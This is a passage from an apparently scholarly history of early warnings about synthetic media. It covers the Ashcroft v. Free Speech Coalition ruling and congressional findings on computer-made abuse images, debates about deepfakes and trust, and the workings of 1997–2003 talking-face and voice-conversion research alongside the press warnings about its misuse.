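Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that a ban on real child pornography targets how people make it, whereas a wholly computer-made picture "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". The government replied that offenders might use such pictures to seduce children. Kennedy answered that the harm would then come from the later crime, and that the state may not ban speech just because it raises the chance of a crime at some indefinite time. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, he added that offenders could use cartoons and candy just as easily.

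The government also argued that artificial pictures helped sustain the market for real ones. Kennedy found this implausible. He reasoned that artificial pictures indistinguishable from real ones would drive the real ones out of the market, since few people would risk prosecution for abusing a child if they could make the pictures on a computer.

The government's last argument was about proof, an issue that the Kimbrough trial had raised. The government wanted to ban both kinds of picture because experts might be unable to tell them apart. Kennedy wrote that this argument "turns the First Amendment upside down", because the state may not suppress lawful speech in order to reach unlawful speech. He was also troubled that the ban could have covered a film of *Romeo and Juliet* or a picture in a psychology manual.

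Some justices took the forecast behind the law seriously. Clarence Thomas, who agreed with the result, wrote that the government might have a compelling interest in regulating some lawful pictures if technology one day thwarted prosecutions. Sandra Day O'Connor, who would have upheld the ban on computer-made images, called the concern reasonable given how fast computer graphics were advancing. John Ashcroft, the attorney general, said the ruling made prosecution "immeasurably more difficult", according to Fox News' *Supreme Court Rejects Child Porn Law*.

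### The House finding of June 2002

Ten weeks later the House Judiciary Committee recommended a replacement bill. In its report, *Child Obscenity and Pornography Prevention Act of 2002* (2002), the committee admitted in finding 7 that there was "no substantial evidence" that any such images in circulation "were made other than by the abuse of real children". This was nine years after the Kimbrough trial and six years after Di Gregory's "soon".

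Congress had also become more careful in its claims about the technology. In 1996 the senators stated as fact that new technology could produce pictures virtually indistinguishable from photographs of real children. In 2002 the House committee said that software could already disguise a picture of a real child or make it look artificial, but that the technology to make an invented child look real "will soon exist, if it does not already". At a hearing in May 2002 the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit group, presented a picture made entirely with an off-the-shelf computer program to demonstrate how hard it was to tell real children from artificial ones.

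Finding 7 is weaker evidence than it looks. Police can't count fakes they don't recognise, and the committee itself wrote that repeated e-mailing and scanning could leave even an expert unsure. The finding also helped the committee, because it implied that defendants who claimed a computer had made their pictures were bluffing. Still, the concession that hardly anyone seemed to be making artificial images is more believable because it was awkward for supporters of a ban on them.

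Prosecutors already faced the problem of proof, however. After a federal appeals court for the western states struck down the same provisions in 1999, prosecutors there generally brought only the clearest cases, in which they could identify the child or the origin of the picture. The possibility of artificial images was therefore hampering prosecutions before many such images had appeared. The five dissenting members, including John Conyers and Barney Frank, pointed out that the Court had already heard and rejected this argument.

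### A harm that legislators named decades early

AI-made images of child abuse did spread, but between 2024 and 2026, almost three decades after the Senate hearing. The senators' warning about wholly artificial images could fairly be called a false alarm in 2002 and prophetic in 2026, because they were right about the harm but gave no date except "soon". They said almost nothing about its scale. The one relevant estimate in the 1996 report came from the Congressional Budget Office, which expected the whole bill to affect very few federal cases.

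They probably misjudged the timing because they thought the obstacle was equipment and its price. The report is full of prices and hardware, and by that measure the means were in place in 1996. But someone using $50 software still had to cut, blend and repaint each picture well enough to pass as a photograph, and few people had the skill or the patience. The misuse they expected required a program that supplied the skill, and nobody at the hearing described one. The seven witnesses were two law enforcement officials, an anti-pornography campaigner, a law professor, a librarian, a psychologist and a lawyer from a children's charity. No computer graphics researcher testified, although one might have said how far off an automatic method was.

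The case also suggests that a law written before a harm has arrived lasts better if it protects real, identifiable people. Parts B and D depended on a chain of predictions about technology, offenders and markets, and the Court wanted a more direct connection between the pictures and a crime. Part C, which protected identifiable children and needed no such predictions, was still in force after the ruling.

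By that reasoning, Congress could have protected adults too. Putting a grown woman's face on a naked body can also damage her reputation, and the same $50 software could have done it. But part C protected only people who were minors when someone took or altered the picture. Virginia's law on faked pictures of adults came in 2019, twenty-three years later. A federal law covering adults would have been harder to defend in court, since the exception in *Ferber* is for children, but the senators did not discuss it.

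### Celebrity nudes made by hand

There was evidence at the time that people also wanted faked sexual pictures of adults. In the 1990s hobbyists used ordinary editing software to put actresses' faces on naked bodies and posted the results online. The *New York Evening Graphic* had already illustrated scandals with staged and composite pictures in the 1920s, often with women in sexual poses, and readers called it the "porno-Graphic".

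Popova's *Reading out of context* places deepfakes in a long line of sexual material that audiences make about celebrities. The most similar form is the "manip", a still picture in which a fan digitally combines a celebrity's face with a pornographic performer's body. Some fan communities carefully add clothes, sweat or bruises so that the picture seems to show a film character rather than the actor. Nobody in those communities mistakes the picture for a real photograph. Popova finds that makers of deepfakes also care little about glimpsing the real person.

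This was useful information for a forecaster in 1997, because people were already doing by hand what face swapping would later automate. They did it slowly, for their own pleasure and mostly without pay, so an automatic tool would have had users as soon as it appeared. The evidence doesn't show how many people made or viewed such pictures, and it concerns famous women, whose photographs were widely available. To foresee that schoolgirls and colleagues would also become targets, a forecaster would have had to predict that ordinary people would publish hundreds of pictures of themselves. The Californian case and Di Gregory's neighbour's child suggested that people who weren't famous could be targets, but they came up in a debate about paedophiles.

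### Is the trouble new, or only the tool?

People made fakes by hand for a long time, so the technology may matter less than the warnings assumed. Habgood-Coote argues this about deepfakes. He criticizes what he calls the epistemic apocalypse, the belief that deepfakes are unprecedented, that they will destroy our ability to learn from recordings, and that the remedy is better detection software.

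The history is the most persuasive part of his argument. Nineteenth-century photographers combined separate negatives of sky and land, and portrait studios hired artists to make clients look better in their portraits. In 1869, after William Mumler was tried over his "spirit photographs" of the dead, the *New York World* asked who could now trust a photograph. It imagined a picture of the preacher Henry Ward Beecher in a woman's embrace, much like the motel bedroom example of 1985, and feared for "private reputation". In 1871 Eugène Appert sold faked photographs of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government. He made them by posing actors and replacing their heads. American newspapers faked pictures so freely that an editor wrote in 1898 that "Everybody 'fakes'".

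Habgood-Coote gives a social explanation for why trust in photographs survived all this. Around 1900 reporters began to use "fake" as an insult, and news photographers then built a professional identity around not faking. He uses this history to answer the philosopher Regina Rini, who had argued that watching a video is like seeing for oneself, so that deepfakes would reduce video to something like another person's word. Habgood-Coote replies that we have always relied on the people who make, edit and publish recordings to follow certain rules, much as we rely on the people who build and maintain thermometers. In his view, deepfakes mean that more people break those rules, which is bad but does not stop us from gaining knowledge from recordings.

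The record from 1985 to 2002 supports his view on trust. Wedding's deadline passed, and newspapers responded in the way he describes. The *Asbury Park Press* in New Jersey banned electronic tampering with news pictures after one of its editors removed a man from a photograph. *National Geographic*, which had moved a pyramid in a photograph to fit its cover, promised never to do so again.

Other philosophers disagree about how much trust we stand to lose. Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, considers deepfakes a serious threat to knowledge. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief*, a post on the Cardiff University blog where Habgood-Coote published a short version of his case, argues that even when we believe a genuine video, our true belief is a matter of luck, because we could easily have believed a fake in the same way. How much luck depends on how many good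 fakes are in circulation, which, as Habgood-Coote himself says, is a question of quantity.

His argument about quantity has aged badly. In 2023 he wrote that most deepfakes were visibly poor, and that a good one took many pictures of the target, a lot of computing power and expertise. Nudify apps need one photograph and no expertise, and by 2026 the European Union had found them common enough to ban. An interviewee in SCETV's *How deepfakes manipulate reality* says that the people who could fake pictures well could once be counted on one hand, and that almost no skill is needed now. The count can't be right, given the portrait studios and the *Graphic*, but the drop in skill is the change that matters. Appert, by contrast, needed actors, locations and a stock of portraits to fake a few scenes.

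How well Habgood-Coote's remedy works depends on who is doing the faking. A norm restrained newspaper photographers because they had colleagues, employers and a reputation to lose, though the *Graphic* carried on faking pictures into the 1930s. By 1989 faking a picture was grounds for dismissal. An anonymous man who makes a sexual picture of a neighbour has no editor who could dismiss him. Habgood-Coote proposes stronger measures for such cases, including removing the profit from deepfake pornography, closing forums and taking down the free software. These are sensible, but they need legislators and companies to act before copies spread, and DeepNude's copycats appeared soon after its maker withdrew it.

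His account of sexual fakes is more convincing. He thinks they harm women by spreading contempt for them, whether or not anyone is fooled. Crippen, however, argues in *Conceptual and moral ambiguities of deepfakes* that the harm of deepfakes depends largely on people mistaking them for photographs. That fits fraud, since a fake nobody believes earns nothing, but it fits the hand-made celebrity nudes much less well, because their makers and viewers knew they were fake.

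## Talking-face research and its warnings, 1997 to 2002

No computer graphics researcher testified when the Senate considered faked pictures in 1996. The following year Bregler, Covell and Slaney (1997), of Interval Research Corporation, presented *Video Rewrite* at SIGGRAPH, the main computer graphics conference. Their program made people in existing footage mouth new words. It changed only the mouth, chin and part of the cheeks, and it did not produce the voice, so someone still had to record or synthesise the words. In 2002 a group at MIT got more convincing results from a much smaller stock of mouth pictures, and newspapers and television reported on the work. Reporters asked the MIT group and its rivals about misuse, so we can compare their answers with what researchers wrote for each other.

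### How Video Rewrite worked

Bregler and colleagues borrowed their approach from speech synthesis. Some synthesisers cut recordings of a real voice into short pieces and join them in a new order, which avoids simulating the throat and tongue. Video Rewrite does the same with film of a mouth. It sorts footage of someone talking into a library of short clips, then picks clips that fit the sounds in a new soundtrack and pastes them onto the speaker's face.

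The program first finds the phonemes in the original footage's soundtrack. Phonemes are the distinct sounds of a language, such as the "p" and the "ee" in "teapot". The researchers trained a statistical model on 4,200 recorded utterances with known phonemes and timings. Given a transcript of what the person in the film says, the model finds when each phoneme begins and ends.

Next the program finds the mouth. In a typical shot the lips are only 40 pixels wide, and existing methods of tracing outlines failed on the inner edge of the lips at that size. The researchers therefore marked points by hand on 26 of their 14,218 images, which was the only manual work in the process, and blended pairs of those images to get 351 marked examples. The program learned from these examples how the points shift as the picture changes. It could then place 54 points on every image, 34 on the mouth and 20 along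 the chin and jaw.

The program then cuts the footage into clips of three phonemes each, called triphones, because the sounds on either side of a phoneme change the shape of the lips. The "t" in "beet" looks different from the "t" in "boot". The word "teapot" gives five overlapping clips: silence-t-ee, t-ee-p, ee-p-o, p-o-t and o-t-silence.

To match a new soundtrack, the program labels its phonemes and looks for a clip for every triphone. The library rarely holds a perfect one, so the program scores each candidate by an error:

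error = α × D_p + (1 − α) × D_s

D_p measures how badly the sounds match, D_s measures how badly the lip shapes match, and the constant α sets how much each counts. For D_p, identical phonemes are at distance 0, phonemes that look different on the lips are at distance 1, and different phonemes that look alike, such as "p" and "b", fall in between. The middle phoneme of the clip counts most. D_s compares the overlapping parts of neighbouring clips frame by frame, using the width of the lips, their outer and inner height, and the height of the visible teeth.

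Suppose that α is 0.5 and the program is choosing a clip for t-ee-p. One candidate has the right sounds (D_p = 0) but joins badly to the clip before it (D_s = 0.8), so its error is 0.4. Another comes from a word with "d" in place of "t" (D_p = 0.1) but joins well (D_s = 0.2), so its error is 0.15 and the program would choose it. Since the best choice for one clip depends on its neighbours, the program searches for the sequence of clips with the lowest error over the whole sentence.

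Finally it stitches the clips into a background film of the same person, which supplies the head movements and blinking. It stretches or squeezes each clip to fit the new sound, lines it up with the face and blends the edges. The mouth comes entirely from the clips, while the jaw line changes gradually from the clip at the chin to the background film near the ears. Misalignment would make the mouth jitter, so the researchers measured it by filming their main subject, Ellen, in a hat that moved rigidly with her head. The average error was 0.6 pixels when she kept still and 1.0 when she moved, on a face about 85 pixels wide and 120 high.

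Eight minutes of Ellen reading a fairy tale contained about 1,700 of the roughly 19,000 triphones that occur in speech, and the program had to use a substitute 31% of the time. With one minute of film it used substitutes 74% of the time, and quality fell gradually as the amount of film shrank. The researchers called the overall quality of their best results excellent, but they relied on an informal panel of observers and ran no controlled test.

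### Putting jokes into Kennedy's mouth

The researchers also tested the program on John F. Kennedy, who could not cooperate, using two minutes of public-domain footage of him speaking during the Cuban missile crisis. The program found the exact triphone (sequence of three speech sounds) it needed only 6% of the time, and his lips sometimes fluttered. On the researchers' web page, under the heading "Re-writing the past", Kennedy appears to deny having met Forrest Gump and to say "Read my lips!" and "I did not inhale", which are lines from George Bush and Bill Clinton. In another clip, Ellen appears to say that she did not say these words.

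In their conference paper, the researchers propose film dubbing, teleconferencing and special effects as uses, and they hope to add eyebrow movements, smiles and real-time operation. They don't mention forgery or any other misuse, and they don't discuss the consent of the person in the film or how a viewer could recognise a synthetic clip. In a later chapter, *Modification of Audible and Visual Speech*, Covell, Slaney and colleagues (1999) suggest sending only the sound of a video call and letting the program supply the moving face.

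The Kennedy clips are better evidence of what the researchers foresaw than their list of uses. They wrote false quotations for a president and labelled the result a rewriting of the past, so they had surely noticed that others could do the same with worse intentions. They may also have thought it harmless, since *Forrest Gump* had shown a doctored Kennedy to cinema audiences as entertainment and they presented their program as a way to get such effects without the labour.

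### *Lying with Pixels*, 2000

Three years later the journalist Amato (2000) made the connection in *Lying with Pixels*, an article for *Technology Review*, a magazine that MIT owns. Most of the article is about live television. Engineers could delete the skater Katarina Witt from film of a 1998 competition, and CBS had digitally placed its logo on buildings around New York during a morning show. But Amato also described Video Rewrite and the Kennedy clips, and warned that political activists might soon stage webcasts in which their opponents said outrageous things.

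Amato's interviewees described further possibilities. Steven Livingston, a professor of political communication, imagined a government faking a famine to attract foreign aid. James Currie, a political scientist at the National Defense University in Washington, thought that a video of Saddam Hussein pouring himself a Scotch would discredit him with Muslim audiences. Eric Haseltine, head of research at Disney's design division, predicted "with absolute certainty" that one person with a laptop would be able to write, act and distribute a film that viewers could not tell from a real one. Norman Winarsky of Sarnoff, a company that developed such software, expected an $80,000 box of electronics to shrink to a card inside a camcorder.

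John Pike, an intelligence analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, was not convinced. He argued that governments and established organisations had too much to lose if they were caught, and that CNN would treat a video from an unfamiliar group as "radioactive". But he conceded that anyone could put a fake on the Internet, where nobody filtered it, and that news organisations might then report that others had reported it. He anticipated the distribution of later deepfakes better than the people who were alarmed, most of whom still thought of television.

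Haseltine was wrong to expect his prediction to come true quickly, since Habgood-Coote could still write in 2023 that a good deepfake took a lot of computing power and expertise. Amato's own warning was more specific than those of the 1980s journalists, who had warned about retouching machines in general. He named one research program and described an abuse of it, in a magazine that engineers read. After July 2000, nobody working on talking faces could reasonably have called such abuse far-fetched.

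### The MIT system

Tony Ezzat, a graduate student at MIT, built the next system with his supervisor Tomaso Poggio, and Gadi Geiger tested it on viewers. In his doctoral thesis, *Trainable Videorealistic Speech Animation* (2002), Ezzat criticised Video Rewrite because it reshuffled old film and could not make a new picture of a mouth. In lecture slides with the same title, Ezzat, Geiger and Poggio put a full library at 20,000 triphones, or about three hours of film. Ezzat wanted a small model that had learned how a particular person's mouth looks and moves.

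Ezzat spent 15 minutes in a television studio filming a woman the group called Mary 101 as she spoke 308 single words and 105 short sentences with a neutral expression. (MIT News' *Realistic animation of human face makes simulated talking look real* gives the length as eight minutes, probably because Ezzat trained the system only on the single words, and the sentences account for the rest.) A program then compressed each picture to 15 numbers, sorted the pictures into 46 groups and kept one picture from the middle of each. The system used these 46 pictures where Video Rewrite had used thousands of clips.

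To capture how the lips move between prototypes, the program takes one as a reference and records where each of its pixels goes in the other 45. Comparing two frames directly failed when the lips had moved more than five pixels, so the program works through a chain of similar frames. It can then describe any mouth with 92 numbers, 46 for shape and 46 for texture. To draw a mouth, it mixes the recorded movements in the proportions given by the shape numbers, warps the prototypes into the resulting shape and blends them according to the texture numbers. In the *Boston Globe* article *At MIT, they can put words in our mouths*, Cook (2002) compared this to mixing any colour from red, green and blue.

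Speech then becomes a path through the space of possible mouths. Each phoneme occupies a region of it, with a centre μ and a spread Σ that the program estimates from the film. For a new sentence the program looks for the path y with the lowest value of

E = (y − μ)ᵀDᵀΣ⁻¹D(y − μ) + λyᵀWᵀWy

The first term grows as the path moves away from the centres of the sentence's sounds, and D keeps long sounds from outweighing short ones. The second term grows when the movement is jerky, and λ sets how much smoothness matters. A sound with a small spread pulls the path close to its centre, while one with a large spread lets the neighbouring sounds influence the mouth's shape more. This accounts for the difference between "beet" and "boot" without a separate clip for each. The first estimates produced a mouth that moved too little, so the program repeatedly corrected its regions until its paths came closer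 to those in the film.

Finally, the program pastes the new mouth onto real footage of the same woman, which supplies natural head and eye movements. Without these movements, Ezzat wrote, the result had an unnerving "zombie" quality. Some of that quality remained, and the group's slides quote a Nobel laureate who thought Mary 101 looked as if she had had Botox.

The system ran on an ordinary computer of 1998, a 450 MHz Pentium II, but it was slow. It took several days to process the original recording and about seven seconds to draw each frame, or three and a half minutes for each second of film. A forger would have had more trouble with the footage, because the person had to face the camera, hardly move and stay in steady light. Even then, the illusion held for only a sentence or two. Cook reported that the system needed at least two to four minutes of suitable film, which was easy to find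 for a newsreader or a president.

### Whether viewers could tell

The MIT group said that viewers could not distinguish its clips from real ones, and newspapers repeated the claim. *Perceptual Evaluation of Video-Realistic Speech* (Geiger, Ezzat and Poggio, 2003) describes the tests in full. Viewers sat half a metre from a screen and watched clips of about two or three seconds. Half were real, and in the other half only the mouth was synthetic. In one test, viewers took their time over each clip. In another, the clips followed at one-second intervals. In a third, viewers saw a real and a synthetic version of the same words and had to say which came first.

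| Test | Viewers | Correct | "Don't know" | Correct among definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single clips | 22 | 54.3% | 12.5% | 62% |
| Single clips, fast | 21 | 52.1% | 2.6% | 54% |
| Pairs | 22 | 46.6% | 28.7% | 65% |

Geiger and colleagues compared the "correct" column with 50%, the score expected from guessing, and found no significant difference. But they counted "don't know" as a wrong answer, so a guesser who sometimes chose it would be expected to score below 50%. The last column leaves those answers out, and in two of the three tests, nearly two-thirds of the remaining answers were right. Viewers could therefore tell real clips from synthetic ones somewhat better than the headline result implies, but they often failed. In the first test, they identified only 34% of the synthetic clips as synthetic.

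The difference was clearer in another test, in which eighteen people tried to lip-read silent clips and recognised 30% of the phonemes in the real ones but 21% in the synthetic ones. But the viewers in all these tests knew that some clips might be fake, while someone watching the news has no reason to check the mouth. When the *Globe* put samples online, one reader in *Lying with video* (2002), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, found the fakes immediately obvious. Another thought that professional editors had been able to make such shots for five years. In 2002 it was possible, at least in a laboratory, to fool most people with a forged video for the length of one sentence.

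### The press coverage of May to July 2002

Cook's article appeared on 15 May 2002, two months before the group presented its work at SIGGRAPH. The text now circulates as a copy on a mailing list, but a list of press coverage that Ezzat, Geiger and Poggio kept gives the same title, reporter and date. Cook wrote that scientists expected the technology to become a powerful tool for fraud and propaganda, and eventually to cast doubt on everything from surveillance film to presidential speeches. He reported that even the scientists involved saw how it could be misused to discredit political dissidents on television, embarrass people with invented videos on the Web, or illegally make trusted figures appear to endorse products. He did not attribute these examples to anyone by name.

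Demetri Terzopoulos of New York University, a leading researcher in facial animation, called the work groundbreaking but said that the field was "on a collision course with ethics". Once anyone could put invented words into another person's mouth, he told Cook, "potentially all hell breaks loose". Matthew Brand of Mitsubishi Electric's laboratory in Cambridge, who had published a method of animating faces from speech, thought it only a matter of time before somebody had enough good video of your face "to have it do what they like". Poggio expected little difficulty in extending his group's method to a moving head, and researchers told Cook that convincing synthetic voices were likely to follow soon.

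Cook also quoted Kathleen Hall Jamieson, then dean of a school of communication. She feared that people would become so distrustful that they could hardly communicate by video, and expected a return to eyewitness testimony, as in the Middle Ages.

Five days later his colleague Ellen Goodman described an example of that distrust in *Creating reality today* (Goodman, 2002). Four men were on trial in Pakistan, accused of murdering the American journalist Daniel Pearl. The killers had filmed the murder, and the court watched the tape three times, but the defence lawyer dismissed it as a fake. Goodman concluded that the most successful product of the new technology would be doubt. The lawyer's claim was an example of the liar's dividend, fifteen years before Trump's claim about the *Access Hollywood* recording. He could have made it even if the MIT program had not existed, as long as his audience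 was willing to believe in fakes.

MIT's own account, published the same week, does not mention harm. Poggio suggested to MIT News that Michael Jordan might sell the right to a virtual version of himself, and that the estates of John Wayne, Marilyn Monroe or Elvis Presley might do the same. He and Ezzat also had in mind newsreaders for the weather and lottery numbers, dubbed films and computer tutors. A market in licensed faces depends on preventing unlicensed use, and Poggio did not say who would do that. He called the technique "inevitable", just another step in several years of progress, which addresses whether anyone could have controlled it but not what it might do.

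By the end of June the group was answering that question. The news agency AP reported that the researchers worried about "mischief or worse", but thought their work no more open to misuse than any other innovation, whether a computer program or a water pump. Ezzat proposed video watermarks, like those that protect banknotes from forgery. A shorter agency report in the Irish Times, *Research promises to take video trickery a step further*, includes both points.

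The water pump is a poor comparison. Almost anything can be misused, but the scientists in Cook's article had named abuses that depended on exactly what this program did. Watermarks would have helped with only part of the problem. A broadcaster could have used them to prove that nobody had altered its tape, which a court might have valued. They would not have hindered a forger who took unmarked footage of a private person and posted the result on the Web, because viewers would not have expected a mark.

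Two other people in the AP report disagreed about how bad things would get. Bob Steele, who directed the ethics program at the Poynter Institute, a school for journalists, feared fabricated evidence and a public that distrusted all news. James Alan Fox, a professor of criminal justice, thought courts would adapt by handling video more carefully. "I still think that seeing will be believing," he said. The computer graphics trade press gave this debate less coverage. In October, *Seeing Isn't Believing* (LoPiccolo, 2002), a short item in a graphics magazine, called the technique "provocative" and the alteration virtually impossible to detect, without further comment.

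### The shortened thesis

Ezzat submitted his thesis on 6 June 2002, three weeks after the *Globe* article. In the acknowledgements he wrote that he had chosen to submit a condensed version because of "the events surrounding" the article, which had detailed "the repercussions of this work". He promised a complete technical report later that year. He did not say what the events were, or why they led him to shorten the thesis.

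Ezzat's decision to condense the thesis looks more like a reaction to publicity than a precaution against forgers. The condensed version still contains the equations, the number of prototypes, the best values for the smoothness settings and the training procedure. As far as the thesis shows, he mainly postponed the details of the viewer tests, which he said would follow in a separate article. The group also demonstrated the technique at SIGGRAPH that summer as planned.

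Still, the sentence matters as evidence. It is the thesis's only reference to harmful consequences, and Ezzat wrote it because a reporter had raised the subject. In the introduction, written nine months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he lists uses such as digital actors, chatroom avatars and agents on a computer desktop, and adds that the subjects "can be regular people, celebrities, ex-presidents, or infamous terrorists". He names no harm, so this is not a warning, and none of the uses he lists obviously calls for a terrorist. But an infamous terrorist would not have come to a television studio to read out 308 words, so Ezzat evidently had in mind people who had not agreed to take part, and he saw them as technically no different from volunteers. An MIT lecture the following year was to present results on "re-animating human subjects and celebrities", according to its abstract.

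### Grading the warnings

The five questions show how much each of these people committed themselves to.

| Warning | Which harm | Who to whom | Route | When | How likely or large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amato, 2000 | Politicians seem to say outrageous things: right | Activists, to opponents: partly right | Video Rewrite: right kind of method | Near future: too early | "Conceivably" |
| Currie, 2000 | Video discredits a leader with his own side: close | Governments, terrorists or campaigners, to a foreign leader: right | Doctored video: right | Soon, if not already: too early | Not given |
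| Scientists in Cook, 2002 | Discredited dissidents, embarrassing videos, false endorsements: right about the videos | Culprits not given; victims named in general terms | Talking-face software: partly right | Once it leaves the laboratory: right | Not given |
| Terzopoulos, 2002 | "All hell": too vague | Not given | Making people say things: right | Not given | "Potentially" |
| Brand, 2002 | "What they like": too vague | "Somebody", to anyone: right about the victims | Enough video of a face: right | "A matter of time": too vague | Certain |
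| Steele, 2002 | Fabricated evidence and public distrust | Not given | Doctored video | Not given | Not given |
| Goodman, 2002 | People dismiss real recordings: right | Defendants and conspiracy theorists, to the public: right | Knowledge that fakes exist: right | Already under way: right | The main effect: too strong |

Nobody in the table gave a year or a number. The specialists of 2002 knew far more about the technique than Wedding and Rawlins, who had at least named dates, though these later proved wrong. Leaving out dates was prudent, but it gave legislators and funders no idea whether to act that year or in twenty years, and it makes some of these warnings nearly impossible to refute.

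Currie's scene with the Scotch most closely resembles the Russian fake video of Zelenskyy, with which a hostile state tried to turn a leader's followers against him. The return to eyewitness testimony that Jamieson predicted did not happen, and Fox was more accurate about the next two decades.

The list in Cook's article matters most to the question of foresight. One item, "embarrass people with fabricated video posted on the Web", describes what a Reddit user did to actresses in 2017, except that it leaves out the sexual content. The technique itself may explain the omission. A program that changes the mouth makes people appear to say things, so scientists who looked at it thought of false speeches and endorsements. Putting someone in a sexual scene requires moving their whole face onto another body, which a different line of research studied. Hobbyists were already doing this by hand, but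 none of the people whom Cook or AP quoted mentioned them.

Specialists could therefore foresee a good part of the misuse by 2002, and some did when a reporter asked. The question may have produced the answers, since anyone asked to name possible abuses of a tool will think of a few, and Cook had a reason to print the most alarming ones. Even so, the scientists named three specific abuses, one of which appeared in recognisable form fifteen years later. Reviewers or funders could have asked the same question in 1997, when Video Rewrite made Kennedy appear to tell jokes.

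## Voice-copying research and its warnings, 1998 to 2003

Video Rewrite could change what a filmed person's mouth seemed to say, but someone still had to supply the voice. Speech researchers were working on that problem separately, and by 1998 they had two methods. Unit selection joins stored fragments of a speaker's recordings into new sentences. Statistical voice conversion learns how one speaker's sounds correspond to another's and changes new speech to match. These researchers attended the same conferences as engineers who built systems to verify callers by voice, and who therefore had a professional reason to worry about impostors.

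### Joining stored fragments

A synthesiser that joins recordings usually uses diphones, snippets that run from the middle of one sound to the middle of the next. American English needs about 1,000 of them. Schroeter (2004), in *Fifty Years of Progress in Speech Synthesis*, explains that early systems typically stored one example of each, cut from a deliberately flat reading, so they sounded monotonous. Unit selection keeps every example from hours of lively speech, sometimes thousands of the same diphone, and picks the best ones for each new sentence.

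The program first turns the text into a list of sounds, each with a desired pitch, length and loudness. It then scores fragments on how badly each one matches the sentence (its target cost) and how badly it fits the one before it (its join cost), and chooses the sequence with the lowest total. Video Rewrite chose clips of a mouth in much the same way.

Schroeter credits the method's success to bigger computers, faster searches and automatic labelling. An expert needed 100 to 250 seconds to label one second of speech, so the ten hours of recordings that a good general-purpose voice could require would have taken at least 1,000 hours to label. Speech-recognition software made that work unnecessary.

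The method came from ATR, a research institute in Kyoto, whose system Chatr went online in 1996. Campbell, in *CHATR the Corpus*, recalls that it was the first to join pieces of recordings without processing them, and that an hour of speech was enough. The team built the voice of Tetsuko Kuroyanagi, a Japanese television star, from a cassette book, with permission, and made it speak English and Korean. For the actor Alan Alda they had only a 20-minute recording, which his studio had made as a challenge. When Adobe demonstrated its voice editor VoCo in 2016, it asked for about as much speech. Anyone who heard Chatr's samples could work out that whoever owned recordings of a famous person could copy that person's voice.

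### Learning a mapping between two voices

Voice conversion makes one person's speech sound like another's. Researchers had tried statistical approaches since the late 1980s, according to *An Overview of Voice Conversion and its Challenges* (2020). Early systems replaced each sound of the source speaker with the nearest entry from a list of the target speaker's sounds, so the output jumped abruptly from one entry to the next. *Continuous probabilistic transform for voice conversion* (Stylianou, Cappé and Moulines, 1998) replaced the list with a smooth mapping from the source speaker's sounds to the target's.

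Both speakers first read the same sentences. The program cuts the recordings into slices of a few hundredths of a second and describes each slice by its spectral envelope, the pattern of strong and weak frequencies that the throat and mouth give to a sound. It lines up matching slices from the two speakers and sorts the sounds into groups, each with a bell-shaped spread. Statisticians call this a Gaussian mixture model. The program then converts a new slice with the formula

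ŷ = Σⱼ P(j|x) [νⱼ + Γⱼ Cⱼ⁻¹ (x − μⱼ)]

Here x is the list of numbers that describes one slice of the source speaker's speech, and ŷ is the estimate of how the target speaker would have produced it. The sum runs over the groups j, and P(j|x) is the probability that the slice belongs to group j. For each group, μⱼ is the source speaker's average, Cⱼ describes how that speaker's slices spread around it, νⱼ is the target speaker's average, and Γⱼ describes how the two speakers' slices vary together. The formula starts from the target speaker's average and adjusts it according to how far the slice is from the source speaker's average.

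Suppose that one number, the frequency of a resonance in the mouth, described each slice. In group 1 the source speaker averages 500 hertz and the target speaker 600, and a change of 1 hertz in the source goes with a change of 0.8 hertz in the target. In group 2 the averages are 700 and 850, and the change in the target is 0.5 hertz. A new slice at 550 hertz would become 640 under group 1's rule and 775 under group 2's. If the slice has a 90% probability of belonging to group 1, the result is 0.9 × 640 + 0.1 × 775, or about 654 hertz. The old list would have returned 600 for every sound near 500, then jumped to 850 for sounds near 700.

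Kain and Macon (1998), in *Spectral voice conversion for text-to-speech synthesis*, used the same kind of mapping but trained it differently. Wilde and Martinez, in *Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis Applied To Voice Conversion*, explain that Stylianou grouped only the source speaker's sounds and then solved equations for νⱼ and Γⱼ, while Kain grouped the paired sounds of both speakers together, which produced all the quantities at once. Kain and Macon also added their mapping to a text-to-speech program that joined diphones, so the program could read any typed sentence in a voice close to the target's without a new set of diphones from that person.

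*Continuous probabilistic transform for voice conversion* reports that formal listening tests found great improvement in quality and naturalness over earlier methods. The converted speech was still far from a convincing forgery. The formula treats each slice of speech separately, so the result doesn't always change over time the way real speech does, as *Semi-supervised voice conversion with amortized variational inference* (2019) points out. When Wilde and Martinez tested their variant of the method a few years later, seven listeners picked the right speaker out of three 79.2% of the time, but rated the speech's naturalness at about 3 out of 5 at best.

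The need for matching sentences was a weak safeguard, because a forger could have transcribed a victim's recorded speech and read the same words himself, without the victim's cooperation. Later researchers removed the requirement. Ye and Young, in *Quality-enhanced Voice Morphing using Maximum Likelihood Transformations*, give as a reason that media companies need to make recordings of unknown speakers sound like "well-known personalities". Other uses that researchers listed were personal voices for talking computers, help for people who had lost their larynx, and telephone interpreting that kept the caller's own voice, the last of which appears in Baudoin and Stylianou's *On the transformation of the speech spectrum for voice conversion* (1996).

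### The Los Alamos demonstration, 1999

*When Seeing and Hearing Isn't Believing* (Arkin, 1999), by a former army intelligence analyst, gave the first detailed public account of what a hostile user might do with a copied voice. It described a recording in which General Carl Steiner, a former head of US Special Operations Command, seemed to announce the overthrow of the American government. George Papcun, a scientist at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, had made it from ten minutes of Steiner's speech, using software that worked almost in real time. Steiner liked the recording enough to ask for a copy. In another fake by Papcun's team, General Colin Powell seemed to say, "I am being treated well by my captors."

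Like the Kennedy clips, these recordings show that the developers had thought about false statements. The Powell sentence is more specific than anything Kennedy appeared to say, because an enemy holding a prisoner would want to broadcast exactly that. But Arkin's only evidence of the recordings' quality is his own impression and Steiner's reaction, and he reports no listening test.

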